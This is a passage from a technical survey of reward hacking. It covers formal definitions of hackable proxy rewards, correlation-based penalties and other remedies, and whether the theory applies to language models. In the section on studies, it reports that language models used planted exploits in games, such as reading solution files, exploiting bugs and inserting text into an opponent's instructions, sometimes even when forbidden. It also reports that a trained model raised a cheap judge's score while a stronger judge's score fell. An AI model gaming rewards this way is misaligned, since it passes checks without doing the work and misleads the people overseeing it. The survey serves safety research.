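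The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's visits, then subtracting r times the rescaled true reward from the rescaled proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward over those visits and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy changes the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). The rest of the proxy gain is r times the true gain, and rearranging gives the bound.

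In the two-state environment, moving from the fair-coin policy to π₁₀ gives χ² = 1. The bound guarantees that the true value rises by at least 1.20, and it actually rises by 1.5. The earlier reversal, from the fair-coin policy to (0.45, 0.2), lowered the true value by 0.10. The bound for that move allows a loss of up to 0.28, so an agent that required a positive bound would not make it.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise the proxy value per step minus σ₂√(1 − r²)·√χ². The base policy has no gain and no penalty, so the best policy under this objective can't have a lower true value than the base policy, though it may not have a higher one. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct an environment where some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards but the bound is never positive.

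The penalty has to apply to visit counts. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on differences in action probabilities give no such guarantee in general. In their counterexample, an agent can stay in a good state or leave it permanently for a bad one with a higher proxy reward. With γ = 0.99, the base policy leaves with probability 1% at each step. Raising this to 2% hardly changes the action probabilities, but the bad state's share of the agent's discounted time in these two states rises from about a half to about two thirds.

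### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments:

- **Traffic.** Self-driving cars merge with human drivers. The true reward depends on commute times and the proxy on average speed, which the cars raise by blocking a motorway on-ramp.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Blood glucose.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
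- **Gridworld.** A robot waters tomatoes. At a sprinkler, it perceives all of them as watered and collects proxy reward for that.
- **Language model.** A small reward model serves as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

In all five, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it without a penalty gave a worse result than the base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

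| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
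| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.94 | not tested |

The two penalties are identical for the language model, because each answer is a single action and doesn't affect which prompt comes next. In the other four environments, the penalty on visit counts did better. It closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and blood glucose environments, but only 11% in the pandemic environment.

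These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever penalty size gave the highest true reward. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out, a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the penalty this way.

### What the base policy leaves out

Under the new definition, whether a result counts as hacking depends on the base policy. In the two-state environment, the policy (0.05, 0) has a true value of 0.76. Reaching it by optimising the proxy counts as hacking if the base policy is π₀₁, which has value 1, but not if it is π₀₀, which has value 0.5. A poor base policy makes hacking easy to avoid, while an excellent one can make even a good result count as hacking.

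Whether a proxy is hackable also depends only on its optimal policies. With π₀₁ as the base policy, the two-state proxy is not hackable, because its optimum has a true value of 4. But if training stopped at (0.05, 0), the resulting policy would still hack the proxy. The original definition covers such intermediate policies. The chi-squared bound also applies to any intermediate policy that does nothing that the base policy never does.

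Another weakness of correlation is that potential shaping changes it. The shaped reward from the earlier example is equivalent to the true reward, but their correlation under the fair-coin policy is only 0.47, much lower than the hackable proxy's 0.92. Doubling the potentials gives rewards of −1, 0, 4 and 2, and the correlation becomes slightly negative. This new reward is not a correlated proxy, even though it is a perfect substitute for the true reward. Removing the shaping from both rewards before measuring the correlation would fix this.

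### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026, keeps the correlation but changes what the agent maximises. Many true rewards have the same correlation r with a given proxy. Its method trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

Let x be the proxy gain divided by σ₂. The worst possible true gain, divided by σ₁, is then

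r·x − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − x²).

The first term is the part of the true gain that the correlation guarantees. The second comes from the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy, which in the worst case is lowest where the new policy spends more time than the base policy. This is the exact worst case, so r, the proxy and the visit counts alone can't give a better bound. For the move from the fair-coin policy to π₁₀, this bound raises the guaranteed improvement from 1.20 to 1.43, close to the actual 1.5.

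In the experiments, the new method had better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive under the true reward. Part of the difference came from the discriminator that both methods use to estimate visit counts. The earlier method trained it too briefly, so its agents still did things that the base policy never did. The correlation does not constrain the true reward for such behaviour, so the true reward can be arbitrarily low. Training the discriminator for longer reduced the problem.

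The designer still has to supply r. The paper offers no principled way to choose it, so r was set by trying several values in each environment and keeping the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose.

### Testing only two policies

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, first released in October 2025, applies the original definition only to the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. Unless the two policies tie under the proxy, the test is whether the optimal policy is at least as good as the reference under the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same threshold but also require a correlation.

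The method trains an agent on a proxy written by a person. People then compare the agent's behaviour with the reference policy's, and a second program learns a correction to the proxy from their preferences. The correction mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy rewarded too highly and leaves other rewards unchanged. The cycle then repeats with the corrected proxy.

The paper proves that once a further round no longer changes the optimal policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes that people judge each trajectory, meaning one complete run of behaviour, by its regret, which is the reward lost by taking actions worse than the best available. Under the corrected proxy, the optimal policy's trajectories have zero regret, so no reference trajectory has lower regret. The corrected proxy matches every human comparison, so the same ranking holds under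 the true reward. Averaging over trajectories gives the result.

For this to work, the human judgements must contain no errors, and the comparisons must include every trajectory that either policy can produce. The experiments didn't meet these conditions, because they simulated noisy preferences based on total reward. Even so, the repaired proxies led to policies that beat the reference in all four environments tested (those listed above, except the language model).

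The blood-glucose environment also shows the limits of testing only two policies. When the agent trained on the repaired proxy for longer than it had during the repairs, its true performance eventually got worse. By then it had reached policies that nobody had compared with the reference.

### How bad is the policy that training produces?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, published in November 2026, objects that hackability doesn't distinguish beneficial policies from harmful ones. It also criticises Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy, because performing worse than an excellent base policy needn't be harmful, and a single threshold can't distinguish a slight failure from a disaster.

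The paper replaces this threshold with two reference points. The baseline value is the value if nobody deploys the agent, and any performance below it counts as harmful. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, as if people had never improved the world to suit themselves. Performance is η-catastrophic if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

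In the paper's example, the state of the world is a cell on a 48-by-48 grid. One cell is the best and another the worst, and people have already moved the world close to the best one. Without the agent, they keep moving it closer, which gives a baseline value of about 7.8. A path unrelated to their preferences is as likely to pass near the worst cell as the best one, so its value averages 0. An agent that achieved a value of 7 would do some harm but undo only about a tenth of the benefit, while one that achieved 2 would undo about three quarters.

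This scale measures the damage but doesn't show which proxies cause it. Calculating the two values also requires a probability distribution over the true reward, the current state of the world and how the world responds to actions. One can write down this distribution for a small grid, but for a real deployment it would be largely guesswork. The original definition needs no such distribution and supports a theorem about every proxy, but it doesn't distinguish minor damage, such as a scratched vase, from severe damage, such as a ruined city.

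### Errors that speed up training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, published in April 2026, questions the assumption that a proxy error is a defect at all. It studies language models that learn by policy gradient, a method that makes answers more likely when they score above the model's current average. In the simplest version of its setting, an answer's logit (the number that determines how likely the model is to give it) grows at the rate

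(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the model's average reward).

A common answer can therefore gain probability faster than a better but rarer one. The paper sorts errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the proxy | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad answer that is initially more common than the best one scores above the model's average but below the best | Harmful: training can stall near it |
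| An answer other than the best one has a wrong score below the model's initial average | Usually harmless |
| An answer that the model almost never gives has a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre answer that is initially more common than the best one scores too low | Can be helpful |

The most surprising kind of proxy error is one that helps training. In the paper's experiment, the true reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. Suppose the model initially gives the best answer with probability 0.001 and the mediocre one with probability 0.1. Its average reward is then about −0.82, and the mediocre answer's logit grows 89 times as fast as the best answer's. Training on the true reward can therefore get stuck on the mediocre answer for very long. If the proxy gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the model moves straight towards the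 best one.

That proxy is hackable because it gives the mediocre answer the same reward as the bad ones, just as the proxy in the three-action example gave b the same reward as c. Yet training on this proxy reaches the best answer sooner than training on the true reward, and the paper proves that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability shrinks.

An unhackable proxy can also make training worse, because unhackability rules out one kind of failure but doesn't determine how well an algorithm learns. For example, multiplying the true reward by 0.01 keeps the policy ordering but makes policy gradient a hundred times slower at the same learning rate.

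The classification depends on the initial model and the training method, and the proofs cover only a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. Errors in rare answers are proven harmless only if the probability of those answers is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The paper's experiments used 13 reward models to train four language models and tested whether the categories helped to predict the results. Ignoring errors that were probably harmless usually improved the prediction, but its correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

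### Comparing the standards

The table compares what each standard guarantees when a proxy or policy meets it.

| Standard | Guarantee | Policies covered | What one must know to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhackable (Skalse and colleagues) | No change of policy raises the proxy value and lowers the true value | Every pair in the set | The true policy ordering |
| Approximately unhackable | No such change loses more than ε of true value | Every pair in the set | A limit on the possible loss |
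| Correlated and not hackable (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Full optimisation is at least as good as the base policy | The proxy's optimal policies | The true values of those policies and the base policy |
| Positive chi-squared or worst-case bound | The new policy is better than the base policy | Any policy that does nothing the base policy never does | The correlation r and both policies' visit counts |
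| Unhackable on two policies (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*) | The proxy's optimal policy is at least as good as the reference, unless they tie under the proxy | Those two | Reliable comparisons of their behaviour |
| Not η-catastrophic (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*) | The agent preserves more than a fraction 1 − η of the benefit at stake | The policy that the designer deploys, on average | A probability distribution over the true reward and the environment |

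*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* isn't in the table because it predicts the effects of errors but doesn't set a standard for a proxy to meet.

The original definition is too strict for deciding whether to use a particular proxy, because it rejects proxies that would work well along with those that would fail badly. It suits a designer who knows nothing about where training will start, how it will proceed or when it will stop. The weaker standards can be met because they assume some of this knowledge, but their guarantees fail if the assumptions are wrong. For example, an agent that does something new can leave the region where r was measured, and one that trains for longer can move beyond the two policies that people compared.

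## What follows for reward design and for training language models?

### A reward for one task

Designers usually write a reward for a single task, such as washing dishes, and hope that the agent will do it without damaging anything else people care about. Skalse and colleagues argue that the theorem undermines this hope. In their argument, the true reward captures everything people care about, and the dishwashing reward is its proxy. The proxy isn't trivial, and it ignores most of what the true reward covers, so the two aren't equivalent, and the theorem implies that they are hackable. They conclude that a reward function has to encode broad human values or risk being hacked, and that encoding those values may be intractable.

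The argument assumes that some reward function expresses those values. David Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that some rankings of policies don't correspond to any reward that depends only on the current state and action. The theorem doesn't apply if people's true ranking is one of these, but this doesn't help a designer much, because no proxy reward could match such a ranking exactly.

The conclusion also depends on what the agent can affect. Suppose a robot can wash the dishes carefully, wash them quickly and break a vase, or do nothing. The dishwashing reward for these actions is 0.9, 1 and 0, while the true reward is 0.9, −4 and 0. The two rewards are hackable. If no vase is within reach, only careful washing and doing nothing remain, and the two rewards are equivalent. Skalse and colleagues write that narrow and broad rewards will "invariably" be hackable, which is too strong. A program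 that can only output chess moves has few ways to harm anything outside the game. The argument is stronger for an agent with a web browser and a bank account, because such an agent can affect much of what people value.

### From "hackable" to "unsafe"

Skalse and colleagues say that rewards learned from human judgements are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that they are almost certainly hackable is well supported, since a learned reward with small errors almost never satisfies the equations for equivalence to the true reward. But it doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimized, because training may never move to a policy that scores higher on the learned reward and lower on the true one. The paper also cautions against strong conclusions and notes that, as of 2022, developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

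The theorem implies that a rising proxy reward isn't enough on its own to certify a policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned reward to find a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. Validation is much easier to achieve than unhackability because the developer only has to compare the trained policy with whatever they would otherwise use, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. The theorem doesn't rule out comparing two policies.

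However, the check needs some measurement of the true reward, and that measurement is usually another proxy. A developer who retrains until a policy passes is optimising for that proxy too. The check is more informative if training never uses it and the developer rarely consults it.

Another option is to inspect what the agent has learned. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, left a language model's parameters unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to raise a flawed proxy reward. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model received reward for following it. The rewritten instructions that produced frequent hacking often described the exploit in plain language. Deleting those passages lowered the proxy reward and raised the true reward.

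These were favourable conditions. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without visible reasoning, because they expected instructions to be most revealing for these exploits. In most runs, they explicitly asked the second model to look for exploits, and the model that edited the instructions was told which exploit to remove.

### What the alternatives change

Skalse and colleagues also name several alternatives to maximising a reward. Each affects a different part of the theorem's set-up.

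| Alternative | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation: copy a demonstrator's actions | The training score is no longer linear in the agent's visit counts | The score can still rise while the true reward falls |
| Constraints: maximise the reward within limits on measured costs | The set of permitted policies is smaller | The set usually still contains an open set, so Theorem 1 applies |
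| Quantilizers: choose at random from the top fraction of a trusted policy's options, as ranked by the proxy | The agent has one policy for each fraction and doesn't maximise the proxy | A smaller fraction can give a higher proxy value and a lower true value |
| Incentive management: redesign the set-up so that the agent gains nothing by influencing, say, its own feedback | The environment or the proxy is different | The theorem applies to the new pair of rewards |
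| Limited optimisation: stop early or restrict the agent's capabilities | Training reaches fewer policies | Every reversal still exists |

Imitation departs furthest from the theorem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* classes it as a deontological objective, meaning one that judges actions rather than outcomes. A common score is the average logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the demonstrator's action. This score can still rise while true value falls. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-action example always picks a. An agent that moves from 50% a and 50% b to 51% a and 49% c gets a better imitation score, but its true value falls from 0.75 to 0.51. An agent that imitates perfectly performs exactly as well as the demonstrator, but it can't be expected to find solutions that people don't know.

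Limited optimisation is the easiest alternative to adopt, but it is hard to know how much is too much. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studies a language model trained on legal questions with a flawed reward, which the model learned to raise by not committing to an answer. The paper reports results at three checkpoints, all within the first tenth of training. Between the first and the last, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was still only 0.007. Three checkpoints are too few to draw a curve, but they show that a small divergence does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy.

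### Does the theorem cover language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives when the text ends. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) adds the usual assumption of a maximum length, which makes the number of states finite.

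The formal setting therefore fits language models. Both papers allow a discount factor of 1, which causes no problem here because every text ends and no state occurs twice, so the visit counts stay finite. The state also contains the whole history, so a mixture of two policies is a stationary policy, and the short mixture proof therefore works without visit counts.

When rewards arrive at the end, a proxy is equivalent to the true reward exactly when its score for each answer equals a positive constant times the true score, plus an amount that may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. The constant has to be the same for every prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a good and a bad answer whose true scores differ by 1. If the proxy scores differ by 2 on the first prompt and by 1 on the second, the proxy can rank the good answer higher on both prompts and still be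 hackable. Giving the good answer 10 percentage points more often on the first prompt and 15 points less often on the second raises the average proxy reward by 0.025 and lowers the average true reward by the same amount.

All this concerns the set of all possible policies, in which every context can have any next-token probabilities. An actual network can represent only a small part of that set, because it has far fewer parameters than the set has independent probabilities. Skalse and colleagues don't make this argument. For scale, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) lists 32.8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens for one Qwen model.

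| Contexts | Number of contexts | Free probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 151,936 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Two tokens | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ten tokens | 6.6 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁵⁷ |

Each context has 151,935 free probabilities, because the last probability follows from the others. Two-token contexts alone have over 100,000 times as many free probabilities as the network has parameters. At the model's full context length of 131,072 tokens, the number of contexts has about 679,000 digits.

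A network's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, except possibly at kinks. The policies it can represent therefore can't fill any region of a policy space that has more dimensions than the network has parameters, just as a smooth curve can't fill any part of a square. This means they contain no open set, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them directly.

Larger networks won't change this, because the number of contexts grows exponentially with context length. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and all of them have far too few parameters even for two-token contexts.

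The network's final layer imposes a separate limit. It computes a score for every token from a list of internal numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that the table of scores for any collection of contexts can't have a rank above the width. The Qwen model's width is 5,120, so its scores in every context are weighted sums of the same 5,120 lists of token scores. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) concludes that a model like this can't give arbitrary probabilities to its vocabulary, however it is trained. This rules out an open set of policies even for one-token contexts, where the network has more parameters than there are free probabilities.

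### Why this gives no assurance of safety

A set of policies without an open subset may or may not allow a useful unhackable proxy. The blind agent's policy in the two-state environment had only one free number, yet the proxy and true reward still ranked two policies in opposite orders.

The network's policies contain no open set, but its parameters can move in every direction, so the slope argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies to the parameters. A reversal exists if, at any one setting of the parameters, the gradients of the two values are both nonzero and point in different directions. Avoiding a reversal would require the two gradients to point in the same direction at every setting of the 32.8 billion parameters where both are nonzero, and nothing guarantees this for an approximate proxy.

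*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model that writes plans. It subtracts a positive multiple of the correctness gradient from the gradient of the training objective. The remainder shows how the objective can rise for reasons other than correctness.

The other half of the proof doesn't carry over to networks. Gradients that always agree imply equivalence on the full set of policies, partly because the policies that score equally under a reward form a connected set. A network's policies may lack this property, so useful unhackable proxies could exist for some networks. Computers store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so a network can represent only finitely many policies. Theorem 2 then guarantees a useful unhackable proxy unless the visit counts all lie on one line, but with so many policies, that proxy may be almost identical to the true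 reward.

The theorem can also apply directly to a small task. Suppose a model answers 1,000 fixed yes-or-no questions with a single token each, so its policy consists of 1,000 probabilities of answering yes. If the network can adjust them all independently near some setting of its parameters, the set of policies it can represent contains an open set, and any useful proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward is hackable.

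### Language models that exploit flawed rewards

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models exploit flaws in practice. It planted exploits in 21 text games and gave the models access to a simulated file system. Software recorded whether a model used an exploit, so the results didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of its behaviour. Twelve models played five runs of each game, and each run consisted of three consecutive games with memory. The table shows the share of runs in which a model used the exploit at least once.

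| Planted exploit | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file containing the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Exploit a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Insert text into the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The overall average was 17.2%, and individual models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments with five models, exploits generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding them reduced their use but didn't eliminate it. In runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had used the exploit once almost always used it again.

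Some of these cases may not be deliberate cheating. The standard instructions didn't forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. But they also found models that restated the rules in their reasoning before breaking them.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, come closer to the theorem's definition of hacking by tracking two scores during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with a cheap language model grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the cheap model and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded the same answers to a separate set of questions.

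Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If we treat the stronger judge's score as the true reward, the peak and final models form a reversal. A constant bias in either judge couldn't produce this pattern, though the stronger judge's errors could still change as the answers change.

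The remedy that Yang and colleagues tested shows that a proxy can do less damage while remaining just as hackable. They left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. On average, this only multiplies the differences between answers' rewards by a constant, before the training algorithm rescales them, so the average proxy still ranks policies in the same order. Yet leaving out about half of the criteria raised the score the stronger judge gave on the science questions late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. That score was still 16.4 points below its peak, so the remedy only slowed the decline.

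The theorem is about which policies exist and would hold even if no language model had ever exploited a reward, so none of these observations tests or confirms it. Roth and colleagues also planted the flaws themselves, so their results measure how often models use an exploit, not whether a proxy must have one.

### An argument from unmeasured quality

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a different argument that reward hacking is inevitable. Their model applies ideas from economics about employees who neglect work that their employer can't measure. Its main premises are:

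- The quality of an agent's work has several dimensions.
- The evaluation covers only some of them.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited effort to divide among the dimensions.

The model also assumes diminishing returns to effort. The agent acts as if each measured dimension had weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the dimension's true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the evaluation's influence on behaviour. An unmeasured dimension gets only (1 − λ)w. Unmeasured dimensions therefore get the least weight relative to their true importance, and the agent puts too little effort into them.

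If two dimensions are equally important but only one is measured, with w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. If quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it and total effort is 1, the agent spends 0.8 on the measured dimension and 0.2 on the other. Total quality is 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

In this model, hacking means falling short of the best possible division of effort, whereas the theorem compares any two policies. An agent that improves with training can therefore still count as hacking in this model if it remains short of the best. The shortfall isn't inevitable, though. If one measured dimension matters so much that the best plan puts all effort into it, the agent may do the same and avoid any shortfall. To rule this out, Wang and Huang need an extra assumption, such as that the first bit of effort in every dimension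 is extremely valuable.

They also argue that hacking gets worse as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions to check and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator who runs five checks per tool covers 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

These assumptions imply that coverage falls, but not that the harm grows without bound. In the square-root example, where only one dimension is measured, the loss falls from 5% to 0.5% of the best total when the number of equally important dimensions rises from 2 to 100. This is because the agent still gives the 99 unmeasured dimensions equal weight, so it divides most of its effort correctly.

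Wang and Huang also treat any single overall score as measuring only one dimension. But a single score can add up all the dimensions, and if the weights are right, maximising it would give the best result. A single score is harmful only if it leaves out a dimension or gets the weights wrong.

Their argument also predicts the direction of the distortion, which the theorem does not. If evaluators reward pleasing answers more than people's true preferences justify, the agent should become more flattering. If they overvalue length, it should become wordier. A developer who can estimate the weights could look for these distortions before deployment. The theorem, however, covers proxies that measure every dimension but get one weight slightly wrong.
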